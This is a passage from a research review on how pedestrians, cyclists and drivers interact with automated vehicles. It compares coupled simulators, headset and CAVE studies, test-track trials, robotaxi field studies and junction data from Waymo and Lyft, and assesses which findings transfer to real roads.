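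The actual times matched less well. Kalantari and colleagues suggest that drivers lost more time in the simulator because both people had been told to hurry and competed to go first, or because braking and accelerating feel different there. The simulated road was also wider, with 4.55 metres for pedestrians to cross compared with 2.5 metres at the real staggered crossing. The extra width takes about 1.5 seconds to cross at an ordinary walking pace, which could account for much of the extra delay.

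In recorded traffic, pedestrians who walked towards the crossing faster also crossed faster, and drivers lost less time waiting for them. Drivers in the simulator could not see how fast pedestrians approached, because pedestrians in the CAVE appeared from behind a bus stop next to the kerb. An AV that starts judging a pedestrian's intention only at the kerb would also miss this cue.

The comparison covers only marked crossings, so it does not show whether the simulator was realistic at unmarked crossings, where pedestrians had no priority and had to rely more on the car.

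### Yielding as a game

Game theory describes situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the other does. The table gives invented payoffs for a pedestrian and a driver who each choose to go or wait. The pedestrian's payoff comes first.

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, 1 | −2, −2 |

A pedestrian and a driver risk a crash if both go and waste time if both wait. This situation has two Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which neither person could do better by changing their own choice alone. In one, the pedestrian goes and the driver waits, and in the other, the driver goes and the pedestrian waits. The payoffs do not determine which of the two will happen.

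A common way around this is to assume that each person chooses at random, with probabilities that give the other the same average payoff for going and waiting. If the driver goes with probability *q*, the pedestrian's average payoff is 1 − 11*q* for going and *q* − 2 for waiting. These are equal when *q* is 25%. The same calculation gives 25% for the pedestrian, so both would wait in 56% of encounters and both would go in 6%.

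In this solution, called a mixed-strategy equilibrium, if the driver's payoff from a crash falls from −10 to −20, the pedestrian becomes more cautious and the driver does not, which most people would not expect. The pedestrian goes only 14% of the time, while the driver still goes 25% of the time because that figure depends only on the pedestrian's payoffs.

Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested whether the Leeds pairs behaved like this. They used two sets of payoffs, one from earlier work by Wu and colleagues and one of their own. Both were based on the risk of a conflict and the time lost by waiting. Risk was 1 divided by the car's time to arrival, so going was less attractive when the car was closer. Their own set added a larger penalty for going first without priority, so its payoffs differed between zebra crossings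 and unmarked ones.

They then solved each set using both the mixed-strategy equilibrium and a dual-accumulator model from behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play such games. In this model, each person builds up a preference for going or waiting over a limited number of steps, while repeatedly guessing what the other is likely to do. The guesses vary at random, so the same situation can end differently.

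The model that combined the team's payoffs with the dual accumulator best predicted who would go first. Its typical error was 70% lower at zebra crossings and 67% lower at unmarked ones than that of the model that combined Wu and colleagues' payoffs with the mixed equilibrium. It could also predict which encounters would take longest to resolve. Because the two models differ in both payoffs and method, these percentages do not show how much of the improvement came from replacing the equilibrium with the accumulator.

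The differences between the models were less clear in the recorded traffic. When Kalantari and colleagues fitted five models to the 562 real encounters, the same dual-accumulator model did best on the combined data, but four of the five fitted well. One of these four was a logistic regression, which estimates the pedestrian's chance of going first without representing the driver's choice. This regression and one of the equilibrium models did best at the staggered crossing after accounting for model complexity.

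The evidence that road users do not follow the Nash equilibrium therefore comes mainly from the simulator, where the researchers had 40 encounters per pair and could fit the models to each pair separately. In real traffic, they could fit the models only to an average across many people, which hides individual differences. Game-theoretic models still have an advantage for building simulated road users, because they represent what both sides might do. But the traffic data give little reason to prefer them for predicting who goes first at a zebra crossing.

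### Two pedestrians and one automated vehicle

Pedestrians who meet an AV may also be watching each other. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?*, put two live pedestrians in front of the same AV in a virtual shared space modelled on part of Amsterdam. Of their 54 participants, aged 17 to 76, 50 took part in pairs. The two people in each pair wore headsets and walked across the same room, and each saw the other as an avatar with a head and shoulders.

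The pedestrians started 4 metres apart on the same side of the road. The AV approached at 15 km/h and always stopped 3 metres short. It had either no display, a green walking figure on the windscreen, or a green zebra crossing projected onto the road. The researchers asked participants to cross at the last moment they felt safe.

The pedestrian farther from the AV took longer to set off, by about 0.2 seconds for every metre between the two. This pedestrian also looked less at the AV and more at the other pedestrian, though only for 0.18 seconds on average, compared with 0.06 seconds for the nearer pedestrian.

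The farther pedestrian did not necessarily take their cue from the nearer one. The nearer one stood between them and the approaching AV, so anyone looking towards the AV would sometimes look at the other person too. The farther pedestrian also had more room and so could set off later, especially after being asked to wait until the last safe moment. Feng and colleagues cite stronger evidence of coordination from two earlier experiments with ordinary traffic, in which pairs often crossed through the same gap without being told to.

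Both people walked more directly across the road in pairs than alone. However, everyone completed the 12 solo trials before the six paired ones, so practice could have had the same effect.

The displays reduced how long people looked at the AV but did not make them set off significantly sooner after seeing it. The displays came on when the AV was 5.6 metres from the first pedestrian. By then, it had slowed to 10 km/h or less and would stop within 2.6 metres, so the displays could save little time. Because the AV yielded to both pedestrians, the experiment cannot show what happens when two people each think a signal is meant for them and only one is right.

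### What the newer platforms add

According to Azimi and Tavakoli's review, most earlier multi-person simulators connected only two people, and none included public transport passengers. Their own platform, released in 2025, includes these passengers as well as drivers, pedestrians and cyclists, and has sensors for eye movements, brain activity and stress. Their three use cases show that the system works but do not establish how people behave.

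CARLAverse, the platform that Rebling and colleagues published in 2026, connects drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who may be in different institutions. Its main innovation is that each station calculates its own vehicle's physics, while a central server runs the background traffic. A steering wheel that pushes back realistically may need up to 1,000 updates a second, too many to send to a distant server and back given the network delay.

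This should make the steering feel right even over a slow connection, but participants still see each other's movements late, which matters more in a study of yielding. Rebling and colleagues describe the architecture and leave measurements of its performance to other papers.

In *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists*, a real AV on a test bench met a live cyclist on the bicycle rig in a shared virtual world. This lets researchers test the car's own driving software with a live cyclist without risking a collision. In selected manoeuvres, the car followed much the same paths as on a proving ground. This is evidence that the test bench is realistic for the car, but it does not show that the cyclist rode as they would on a road.

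Most signals travelled fast enough for the two to interact in real time. Pedalling power data arrived late, probably because of the commercial trainer, and the cyclist's virtual arm lagged by different amounts when raised and lowered. Researchers would need to fix the arm delay before studying whether an AV responds properly to hand signals.

*TransCAVE-E* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for up to four people that lets outside software control the AV's display during an encounter. It reports an experiment in which 32 pedestrians met a car that either yielded or drove past at a steady 25 km/h. The car had no display, a display that came on whenever the car was within 25 metres, or an adaptive display. For the adaptive display, a program checked ten times a second whether the pedestrian and the car seemed to have conflicting intentions, such as both hesitating or both trying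 to go first. The display stayed off if they did not.

The adaptive display made pedestrians' decisions about 13% more efficient. It also reduced distracting looks at the display by 17% when the car yielded, and the number of messages by 40% when the car did not yield. A display that stays off when nobody needs it could reduce clutter when several AVs signal at once, though this experiment had only one AV with a display. The car followed a script, so only the display responded to the pedestrian.

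In the platform's other use case, drivers turned left across the path of an oncoming AV whose display could give false information about what the AV would do. The researchers thought a false message might sometimes lead the driver to make a safer choice. They call this prosocial deception and report that it may improve safety in some dangerous encounters.

The researchers warned one group of drivers that the display might be false, and they conclude that lower trust can make encounters less efficient. This is a serious problem for deceptive displays, because drivers who discover the deception would have good reason to ignore the display even when it is accurate. Both use cases also paired one live participant with a computer-controlled vehicle, so neither shows how several people would respond to the same display.

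## Do people behave in a simulator as they do on a real road?

Kalantari and colleagues compared pairs of drivers and pedestrians in simulators with recorded traffic. At each gap size, pedestrians went first about as often in the simulators as on the road, but drivers were delayed almost two seconds longer in the simulators. The simulators may therefore be better suited to studying who goes first than to measuring delay.

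A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as reality, and relative validity if effects have the same direction and a similar size in both. *VR Pedestrian Simulator Studies at Home* (2021) gives the example of walking speed. If people walk equally fast in both settings, the simulator has absolute validity for walking speed. If using a phone slows them down by a similar amount in both, it has relative validity for the effect of phones, even if everyone walks more slowly in the simulator.

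The invented figures below show relative validity without absolute validity.

| Average delay before crossing | Real road | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Car without a display | 3.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Car with a display | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Time saved by the display | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |

Delays are one second longer in the simulator than on the road, but the display shortens them by one second in both settings. A carmaker could use this simulator to decide whether the display helps, but not to predict how long the car will have to wait. Whether the display's effects in the two settings are similar in size depends on the measure, since one second is 33% of the delay on the road and 25% in the simulator.

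A simulator can also be valid for one effect and not for another, so researchers have to check each effect separately.

### The same gaps on a test track, in a CAVE and in a headset

In *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021) gave the same task to three groups of 30 people aged 20 to 35. One group stood beside a real lane in a car park near Munich, one used a CAVE and one used a headset simulator that copied the car park. Two cars passed at 30 or 50 km/h, one to five seconds apart. Participants stepped forward when they would have started to cross between the cars, but went no further.

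| | Test track | CAVE | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps accepted | 47.5% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| Average start, relative to the first car passing | 0.27 s before | 0.35 s after | 0.16 s after |
| Accepted gaps that left too little time to cross (calculated) | 3.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% |

The average starting times come from *VR Pedestrian Simulator Studies at Home*, which covers only each person's first ten trials. People on the track usually set off before the first car had completely passed. The CAVE group started about 0.6 seconds later than the track group, long enough to walk almost a metre.

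People accepted more gaps at the higher speed in the simulators, but speed made little difference on the track. The CAVE group accepted 41% of gaps at 30 km/h and 49% at 50 km/h, whereas the track group accepted about 47% and 48%. The headset group also accepted more at the higher speed. An increase with speed is expected if people judge gaps partly by distance. The difference between the track and the simulators is less certain than these percentages suggest, because the statistical model's estimate of the speed effect on the track was two thirds as large as in the simulators and too imprecise to rule out an equal effect.

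In the CAVE, but not in the other settings, people started later when the gap was longer, probably because of the equipment. This CAVE had no picture on the floor, so the first car disappeared while it was directly in front of the participant. Someone with plenty of time could reasonably wait until it reappeared on the other side.

Each group contained different people, and the track was in Germany while both simulators were in France. Schneider and colleagues think national habits are unlikely to explain the results, but the design does not rule this out.

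*VR Pedestrian Simulator Studies at Home* repeated the task with 60 people who looked at a smartphone through a cardboard viewer and pressed a button. They accepted 39% of gaps in the laboratory and 42% at home, and started 0.24 and 0.34 seconds, respectively, after the first car had passed. The results with the cardboard viewer were therefore as close to those from the track as the results from the expensive simulators were. In an earlier test of the same task, 13 people wore augmented-reality glasses, which add virtual cars to a view of the real surroundings. They accepted only 28% of gaps. This is weak evidence because so few people took part, but it suggests that real surroundings do not help much if the cars are still virtual.

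### Judging by distance instead of time

A comparison is more convincing if the same people take part in both settings, as 30 people did in Feldstein and Dyszak's *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments* (2020). They watched a single car approach and stepped back when they thought it was no longer safe to cross. According to Schneider and colleagues' summary, they stepped back when a real car was about 2.8 seconds away, but waited until a virtual car, seen in a headset, was about 2 seconds away. It made no difference which setting came first.

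Participants responded to the car's time to arrival on the real road, but in the headset they responded to its distance and neglected its speed. Someone who always steps back when the car is 20 metres away has 2.4 seconds left if it is travelling at 30 km/h, but only 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h.

In the Leeds CAVE, Tian and colleagues found that people were more willing to cross in front of a faster car than a slower one when both would take the same time to arrive. Part of that effect may come from the simulator. If pedestrians allow for speed better on a real road, a safe speed limit for AVs based on such results would be too low.

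In Feldstein and Dyszak's experiment, whether the car was light or dark affected decisions in the headset as it did on the road. The simulator therefore had relative validity for colour but not for speed.

### A real automated vehicle and its virtual copy

Neither of these experiments involved an AV or a car that yielded. *Behavioural Gap Assessment of Human-Vehicle Interaction in Real and Virtual Reality-Based Scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) recreated in virtual reality a marked crossing at the University of Alcalá in Spain and the AV that drove there. Eighteen people aged 24 to 62 walked across in front of the car. It approached at 30 km/h and braked gently (0.9 m/s²) or harder (1.8 m/s²), with or without a display that changed from red to green after the car had covered 30% of its braking distance.

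Without the display, people waited longer in virtual reality and set off when the car was closer. They also felt less safe, and this difference was clear when the car braked gently. With the display, neither the car's distance nor how safe people felt differed significantly between the settings.

The display therefore had more influence in virtual reality, where it led people to start crossing when the car was farther away, with both gentle and harder braking. On the real crossing, it did so only when the car braked gently. People on the real crossing also left more room in front of a gently braking car without a display than in front of a harder-braking car with one, but this difference was not significant in the headset.

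Martín Serrano and colleagues found that the virtual light was more conspicuous than the real one and suggest adjusting its brightness. Sunlight makes a real display harder to see, whereas programmers can make a virtual one as bright as they like. Headset experiments may therefore overstate how much time a display saves, even when they are right that it saves time.

Participants also looked at the virtual car for longer than at the real one in all four conditions, mostly while they were crossing. The researchers attribute this to curiosity, but the jerky picture may have contributed. It updated only 15 to 20 times a second, so a car at 30 km/h jumped about half a metre with each update. Half the participants had never worn a headset before.

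The sample was small, and the real car carried a backup driver and a supervisor who could stop it, which may have reassured people on the road. The car also stopped in every trial the researchers analysed, so the experiment cannot show whether a headset exaggerates over-reliance on a false signal as well as the benefit of a correct one.

### Older pedestrians stop more in virtual reality

Wiczorek and Protzak (2022), in *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing*, tested a device that vibrates on the wearer's arms near a kerb to remind them to stop and look. The study involved no AVs, but unlike the other comparisons, its participants were at least 65 and its field test took place on ordinary streets. Twenty-three people used the device in a headset simulation, and 26 others used it on a quiet route with 13 crossings in Berlin. All of them pushed a walking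 frame.

People turned their heads more often with the device in both settings, although the increase on real streets was small and not quite statistically significant. In virtual reality, people also stopped slightly more often with the device, 2.2 times in 18 trials compared with 1.6 without it. On real streets, people stopped too rarely for the researchers to analyse stopping, so they measured the time people took to approach the road instead. The device made no difference to approach time.

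Wiczorek and Protzak suggest that people in virtual reality crossed the way they thought one should, whereas on the street they habitually checked for traffic while walking. This is plausible, but the settings differed in other ways. The virtual device always worked, while the real one missed 8% of kerbs, and the real streets had uneven ground that people had to watch. Wiczorek and Protzak say the data are not statistically comparable.

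### Trust on the road and in the simulator

*Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles* (Parkin, Crawford and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger trial, with 134 participants aged 18 to 79 who mainly walked, cycled or drove. An AV turned into a side road, overtook a parked car and drove over a zebra crossing, sometimes giving way to a pedestrian or cyclist played by a member of the research team. After each manoeuvre, participants rated their trust in the AV from 0 to 10.

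On the road, which was closed to the public, the pedestrians and cyclists watched from the pavement and the drivers sat in the AV. In the simulator, everyone sat inside the vehicle, so for the pedestrians and cyclists the viewpoint changed as well as the setting. To help the cyclists stay in their role, the researchers gave them the front passenger seat and put a bicycle on a rear rack.

Seventy-six people completed enough trials in both settings for a direct comparison.

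| Average trust (0 to 10) | Road | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing, empty | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Zebra crossing, AV stops for a pedestrian | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Overtaking a parked car, nobody coming | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Overtaking a parked car, AV gives way to a cyclist | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Turning into an empty side road | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Turning, AV gives way to a pedestrian | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Turning, AV gives way to a cyclist | 8.2 | 8.2 |

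The averages are close, and only two of the seven differ significantly. The largest difference, at the empty zebra crossing, probably arose because this event always came first, when the simulator's sudden acceleration and noise had just startled people.

Average trust was similar in the simulator and on the road, but the effects of the AV's manoeuvres differed. On the road, people trusted the AV more after watching it give way to a cyclist at the parked car, but in the simulator they did not. At the side road, giving way to a cyclist raised trust significantly only in the simulator. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the simulator worked well, and might then misjudge which manoeuvres build trust.

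The trial is weak evidence about how far the trust pedestrians show in a simulator carries over to the street. Participants did not have to step in front of the AV in either setting, so they were rating a vehicle that could not hurt them. Parkin and colleagues had wanted participants to interact with the AV themselves on the road, but could not arrange this for safety and insurance reasons.

### Is virtual behaviour riskier or safer?

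| Comparison | What people did in the simulator | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, headset | accepted fewer gaps | safer |
| Schneider and colleagues, CAVE | accepted about as many gaps but started later | riskier |
| Feldstein and Dyszak | stepped back later | riskier |
| Martín Serrano and colleagues | waited longer when there was no display | safer |
| Wiczorek and Protzak | stopped more often | safer |

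Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in their tasks. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality are slower to commit to either accepting or rejecting a gap. When participants must step forward to accept a gap, this delay makes them miss it and look cautious, but when they must step back to reject one, it lets the car come closer and makes them look reckless.

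The choice of measure matters too. Martín Serrano and colleagues interpret setting off when the car was closer as a sign of caution, because people had watched it brake for longer. If the car had kept its speed, setting off when it was that close would have been dangerous.

Slow decisions do not explain why the CAVE group accepted 18% of two-second gaps at 50 km/h, compared with 7% on the track. Judging gaps by distance could account for the difference, because two seconds at that speed is 28 metres, which may look like enough room.

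*Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety* reports no significant difference between real and virtual settings in people's intention to cross, estimates of distance or perceived risk. Only their estimates of speed and their sense of being there differed. It concludes that virtual reality is suitable for evaluating pedestrian safety at up to 25 mph (40 km/h). But finding no significant difference does not prove that two settings are equivalent. *VR Pedestrian Simulator Studies at Home* tested for equivalence with 30 people per group and could not show it for crossing decisions, even between the two groups that used the same cardboard viewer.

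### Likely causes of the differences

Poor perception of speed and distance mainly distorts which gaps people accept and when they start to move. Schneider and colleagues' headset shows each eye a picture 1,440 pixels wide across roughly 110 degrees, or about 13 pixels per degree. At that resolution, a car 67 metres away is about 20 pixels wide, and one second of gentle braking changes its image by less than 1%, or about a fifth of a pixel. Headset experiments may therefore underestimate how well people can detect early braking, which would make displays on automated vehicles look more necessary than they are.

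Faster cars also leave less time to look. If people can judge a car only within 100 metres, they have 12 seconds at 30 km/h and 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h. *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, a study of people who have lost half their field of view, suggests sharper displays, longer approaches and sound as remedies. But resolution cannot be the whole problem, because results with the cardboard viewers were not much worse than with the headset.

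The lack of danger in a simulator should make people bolder, and it makes collision counts and fear ratings especially doubtful. But it does not explain why the headset group accepted fewer gaps than the track group, who never crossed and so were not in danger either. Participants in the simulators said they would be more cautious on a real road, but the people facing real cars accepted the most gaps. Participants' predictions are therefore a poor way to correct for the missing danger.

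Fear of walking into something can have the opposite effect and distort walking speed. In *Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real environments*, Zou, Chen and colleagues had 179 people cross a real site and a matching virtual one. They recommend a spacious room and a walk of about 2.8 metres to keep movements close to natural, but that distance is shorter than the width of most lanes in the experiments described so far.

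Repeating a task makes the traffic predictable, as *Are eHMIs always helpful?* acknowledges of its own trials. This distorts anything that depends on surprise or learning, including trust, looking and responses to a failed display. Schneider and colleagues' track group also repeated the task 20 times, so repetition does not explain why the track results differed from the simulator results. It does make both settings unlike an ordinary street, where a pedestrian meets a particular car once.

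People who know they are being watched may also behave as they think they should. This Hawthorne effect probably affects questionnaire answers, stopping and looking the most. The cardboard experiment offers a rough test, because half the participants took part at home with no experimenter present. They accepted about as many gaps as the laboratory group but felt they behaved more as they did every day. They were also less careful with the task. The researchers excluded 19 implausibly late button presses from the home group's starting times, compared with two from the laboratory group's.

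Participants may also decide differently in a simulator because they want to cooperate. If an experiment offers only short gaps in traffic, they may think the researchers want them to cross and accept a gap they would refuse on the street.

Whether participants click a mouse or walk affects when they cross more than how often they cross. *Pedestrian Behavior in Static and Dynamic Virtual Road Crossing Experiments* (2024) compared 30 people who clicked a mouse in a CAVE with 30 who walked. Both groups crossed about equally often, but the walkers generally started later. Part of that delay came from the experiment's design, because the car appeared while the walkers were still 3 metres from the kerb.

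### Which findings transfer best and worst

These findings transfer best:

- **Longer gaps:** people accept longer gaps more often on the track and in every simulator, although the exact percentages differ.
- **Who goes first at a zebra crossing:** the coupled simulators reproduced how this changes with the gap.
- **Gentle, early braking:** people set off with the car farther away on both the real and the virtual crossing in Alcalá.
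- **The direction of a display's effect on feelings:** a correct display that people understood made them feel safer in both settings.

These transfer worst:

- **The size of a display's effect:** the virtual display influenced people more than the real one, and the comparison covers only one design.
- **The effect of vehicle speed:** people in simulators rely too much on distance.
- **Exact times and safety margins:** an error of half a second can decide whether a pedestrian clears the lane.
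- **How often people stop or look:** both can increase in virtual reality, where people may be curious or on their best behaviour.
- **Collision rates:** nobody can reproduce them safely with real cars, and the lack of danger affects them directly.

It is harder to judge whether simulator findings about cyclists apply to real roads. *How realistic a bicycle simulator can be?* (2025) compares the speed and road position of 32 people at two real sites and in virtual copies of them. Speed and position show whether people ride naturally in a simulator, but not whether they would yield to an AV as they would on a real road.

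## What happens on public roads

Researchers who want to control how a real vehicle moves use a test track or a closed path, usually with a hidden driver. They can repeat a vehicle's approach and time people's steps to a fraction of a second, but participants know they are in an experiment. On public roads where robotaxis carry passengers, the traffic and the risk are real, but researchers can't control the encounters.

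### Do cyclists notice an empty driver's seat?

Many arguments for external displays are based on the driver's absence, so it matters whether people notice it. Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, tested this with 37 cyclists on a closed bicycle path at a Dutch university. A grey Toyota approached at about 10 km/h and stopped 1.5 metres short of the path. In half the encounters, its driver wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat.

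The cyclists first rode past the car four times without knowing that it might be driverless. In interviews afterwards, 11 of them (30%) mentioned that the driver had been missing. Another 19 mentioned a driver but not an empty seat, and seven did not mention a driver at all. The researchers then explained that the car sometimes drove itself, and asked the cyclists to ride four more laps and call out whether they saw a driver. They were right in 127 of 136 encounters (93%).

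The interviewer asked only general questions, such as whether anything had stood out, so more than 30% may have noticed. Still, the results suggest that cyclists can see into a slow car but often don't look for the driver. Looking also takes attention. When the cyclists had to check for a driver, they spent 45% of the last ten seconds looking at the car, up from 27%, and slowed down slightly more. The path was otherwise empty and the car was slow, so cyclists in traffic probably couldn't do much better than 93%.

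In most simulator experiments, participants know that the vehicle is automated, which may make them think about the driver more than a passer-by would. But robotaxis are easier to recognise than ordinary cars. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 US residents who regularly encountered driverless cars, and 50 said they recognised the cars by their sensors.

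### A light band on a real van

*From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a display makes people cross sooner in front of a real vehicle. On a test track in Braunschweig, Germany, 43 participants stood beside a street 5.2 metres wide as a Mercedes van approached at 30 km/h. Dark film hid the driver, and ear muffs kept participants from hearing the electric van slow down.

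The van began braking either gently at 27.5 metres away or harder at 20 metres, and in both cases it stopped 7.5 metres short. A cyan light band under the windscreen was off, glowed steadily to show that the van was driving itself, or started to pulse at 27.5 metres to show that it would yield. The researchers had explained and demonstrated both signals.

With the pulsing light, participants set off on average 1.5 seconds after the van began braking, compared with 2.5 seconds with no light and 2.7 seconds with the steady light. Simulator studies show a similar difference of about a second. However, the researchers asked participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was yielding, which encouraged them to act on the signal.

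The timings also suggest what people were responding to. At 30 km/h, the van took 0.9 seconds to travel between the early and late braking points. Adding those 0.9 seconds to the late-braking times makes the two conditions comparable, and the van's speed can be calculated from its braking rate.

| When the average participant set off (calculated) | Early, gentle braking | Late, harder braking |
|---|---|---|
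| No light: time since the van was 27.5 m away | 3.1 s | 2.8 s |
| No light: speed of the van | 11 km/h | 11 km/h |
| Pulsing light: time since the van was 27.5 m away | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Pulsing light: speed of the van | 18 km/h | 19 km/h |

Without a light, participants waited until the van had slowed to about 11 km/h, regardless of how it braked. With the pulsing light, they set off about two seconds after the pulsing started, even when the van had kept its speed for almost half that time. Seven participants crossed before the late-braking van had started to slow.

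The light was always right, so these people were not making a mistake by relying on it. But people in the CAVE failure trials ended up in the road by relying on the light, which suggests that some people will also step out because of a light when the vehicle is real. Lau and colleagues did not test a false signal. On the two trials in which the van drove past, the light was off and participants knew in advance that the van might not stop.

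The track results do not support the simulator finding that early braking makes people cross sooner. Without a light, people set off 0.2 seconds later when the van braked early, though the van was then about 10 metres away instead of 9. The two braking patterns may have been too similar to show much difference.

### Three sessions with a display, and a shuttle in Chemnitz

Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022), in *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, studied whether people respond differently to displays as they gain experience. They recruited 21 people in their twenties for three sessions over five days, but analysed the results of only 17 because three had found out about the hidden driver and one did not finish.

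Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross in front of a car approaching at 20 km/h. In each session, the car first had a visible driver and no display, then was presented as an AV and had a light band on its roof. For one group, the band showed only that the car was driving itself. For the other, the part of the band nearest the pedestrian also lit up, and pulsed if the car was yielding.

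When the car did not yield, experience, supposed automation and type of display made no significant difference to how safe people felt. When it did yield, people felt safe for more of the approach as the sessions went on. The share rose from 70% to 84% with the ordinary car and from 80% to 86% with the AV, though the AV's rise was not statistically significant. The ordinary car always came first, so its low starting share may only show that people were getting used to the button.

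The researchers conclude that experience makes the fuller display more reassuring at close range. By the third session, everyone who saw it felt safe when the yielding car was less than 10 metres away. But the groups had only seven and ten people, and the overall scores did not differ significantly between the displays.

In July and August 2026, researchers from Chemnitz and Berlin tested an automated shuttle on a university campus. The German science news service idw published their first results in *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026). Pedestrians' experience of the encounter did not differ significantly according to whether the shuttle appeared to be automated, driven by a person on board or driven remotely. In a separate study, how the shuttle braked and where it stopped made a substantial difference.

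This fits the simulator evidence that how a vehicle moves matters more than whether it is labelled "automated". However, the announcement gives no sample or effect sizes, and it reports people's perceptions, not when they crossed.

### Twenty minutes in a robotaxi zone

In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) took 33 people, nearly all under 35, to a zebra crossing without traffic lights in a part of China where commercial robotaxis operate. For 20 minutes, participants crossed as often as they could among cars, buses, trucks and robotaxis. A car from the robotaxi company Pony AI drove through repeatedly to provide enough encounters. The researchers told participants it was fully unmanned, but it carried a safety driver, who never intervened.

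The paper reports that trust in AVs rose, but its published table does not clearly test the average change. The p-value for the difference between before and after is 0.2, well short of significance, though this does not show that trust stayed the same. The statistical model lets the change depend on how receptive each person was to AVs, so the p-value appears to apply to someone with a receptivity score of 0, which is below the scale's minimum of 1.

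Receptivity was significantly more closely linked to trust after the crossings than before. Each extra point of receptivity was associated with 0.69 points more trust beforehand and 0.82 points more afterwards. But participants answered the receptivity questions only at the end, along with the second trust questionnaire. A good experience could have raised both scores, and people tend to give similar answers to questionnaires they complete together.

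People who said they often made mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without checking for traffic, trusted AVs more. Chang and colleagues suggest that these people learned to trust the cars because the cars responded safely to their mistakes. That would be worrying, because it would encourage the least careful pedestrians most. However, the final model did not show that they gained more trust than others during the experiment, so they may have trusted AVs more before it began.

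The study had no comparison group that spent 20 minutes crossing among ordinary cars only, and all the AVs drove safely. A drone recorded everyone's movements, but the published results cover only the questionnaires, so they do not show whether people began to cross sooner or look less, as participants in the two-session headset experiment did.

### What people who meet driverless cars say

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed people who had encountered AVs over a much longer period. Of the 34 participants who said how often they met AVs on foot, 26 did so at least once a week. The researchers counted how many people raised each topic.

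| What participants described | Number of people (out of 52) |
|---|---|
| Being more cautious around AVs | 19 |
| Waiting for the AV to pass | 17 |
| Taking advantage of the AV, for example by cutting it off or stepping in front of it | 10 |
| Feeling unsafe, or less safe than around human drivers | 25 |
| Feeling safe, or safer than around human drivers | 20 |
| AVs that stopped or got stuck and blocked traffic | 27 |
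| AVs that kept going and hit or nearly hit someone | 8 |

These figures count what participants mentioned, so they can't be read as survey percentages. Someone who did not mention being cautious may still have been, and the same person can appear in several rows. Some participants also talked about partially automated Teslas, which have a driver. Still, the interviews show that regular contact with AVs does not make everyone bold or trusting. One participant said, "I probably won't cross in front of it." Nineteen participants expressed trust, and the same number expressed distrust.

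Twenty people were unsure whether an AV had detected them, much like Tran and colleagues' participants in front of stationary cars. Nine said they made eye contact with AVs, and seven used gestures or head or body movements, although 26 said they knew little about how to communicate with the cars. Thirty-one mentioned eye contact with human drivers. Observers in Leeds, Athens and Munich rarely saw explicit gestures, but they did not record eye contact, so their findings do not contradict these reports.

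When asked about possible displays, 37 people supported screens with symbols or text. Sixteen considered displays unnecessary because AVs already drive so cautiously, and eight saw them as a temporary way to build trust. These are opinions about imagined displays, so they do not show how people would respond to real ones. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed more than 1,200 people in Pittsburgh and found that views differed between demographic groups, but this survey also measured opinions rather than how people cross the road.

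### How drivers treat Waymo and Lyft cars

An AV's sensors record the vehicles around it, so researchers can use the recordings to study unstaged encounters. Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, used recordings from Waymo cars in six US cities and from Lyft's automated cars in Palo Alto. At junctions where every approach has a stop sign, they found 2,609 encounters in which two vehicles' paths crossed or merged.

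The table covers crossing paths. The gap is the time between the first vehicle leaving the spot where the paths cross and the second vehicle reaching it. The braking figure is the hardest deceleration the second vehicle would have needed to stop before that spot.

| Who went first, then second | Waymo data: gap | Waymo data: braking | Lyft data: gap | Lyft data: braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 4.1 s | 0.53 m/s² | 4.7 s | 0.61 m/s² |
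| AV, then human | 3.8 s | 0.69 m/s² | 3.9 s | 0.88 m/s² |
| Human, then AV | 5.3 s | 0.39 m/s² | 7.4 s | 0.65 m/s² |

When the AVs went second, they left more room than human drivers did, especially Lyft's. Human drivers left somewhat less room when they followed an AV than when they followed another human, although this difference was not significant in the Waymo data. They also had to brake harder behind AVs, which the researchers attribute to drivers finding AVs hard to predict. The braking was still gentle, since even 0.88 m/s² is less than the 1 m/s² of the slowly braking cars in Wilbrink and Oehl's headset experiment. The averages do not show that AVs often forced people to brake hard, though a few dangerous encounters might not be visible in them.

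Rahmani and colleagues also calculated, moment by moment, which vehicle would arrive first if both kept their speed. Human drivers who went first had more often been on course to arrive second with a Lyft car than with a Waymo. The researchers conclude that drivers took advantage of Lyft's more cautious cars. However, a Lyft car that waited would produce the same pattern even if the human driver had not been pushy. The "always yield" AV in the junction simulator raised the same problem.

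The difference between the companies may also partly reflect where the cars drove. Human drivers left longer gaps for each other in the Lyft data too, so Palo Alto may have calmer junctions. But Lyft's cars waited more than two seconds longer than Waymo's, while the human drivers' gaps differed by only 0.6 seconds. Automated vehicles therefore do not all drive the same way, and a result for one company's cars may not hold for another's.

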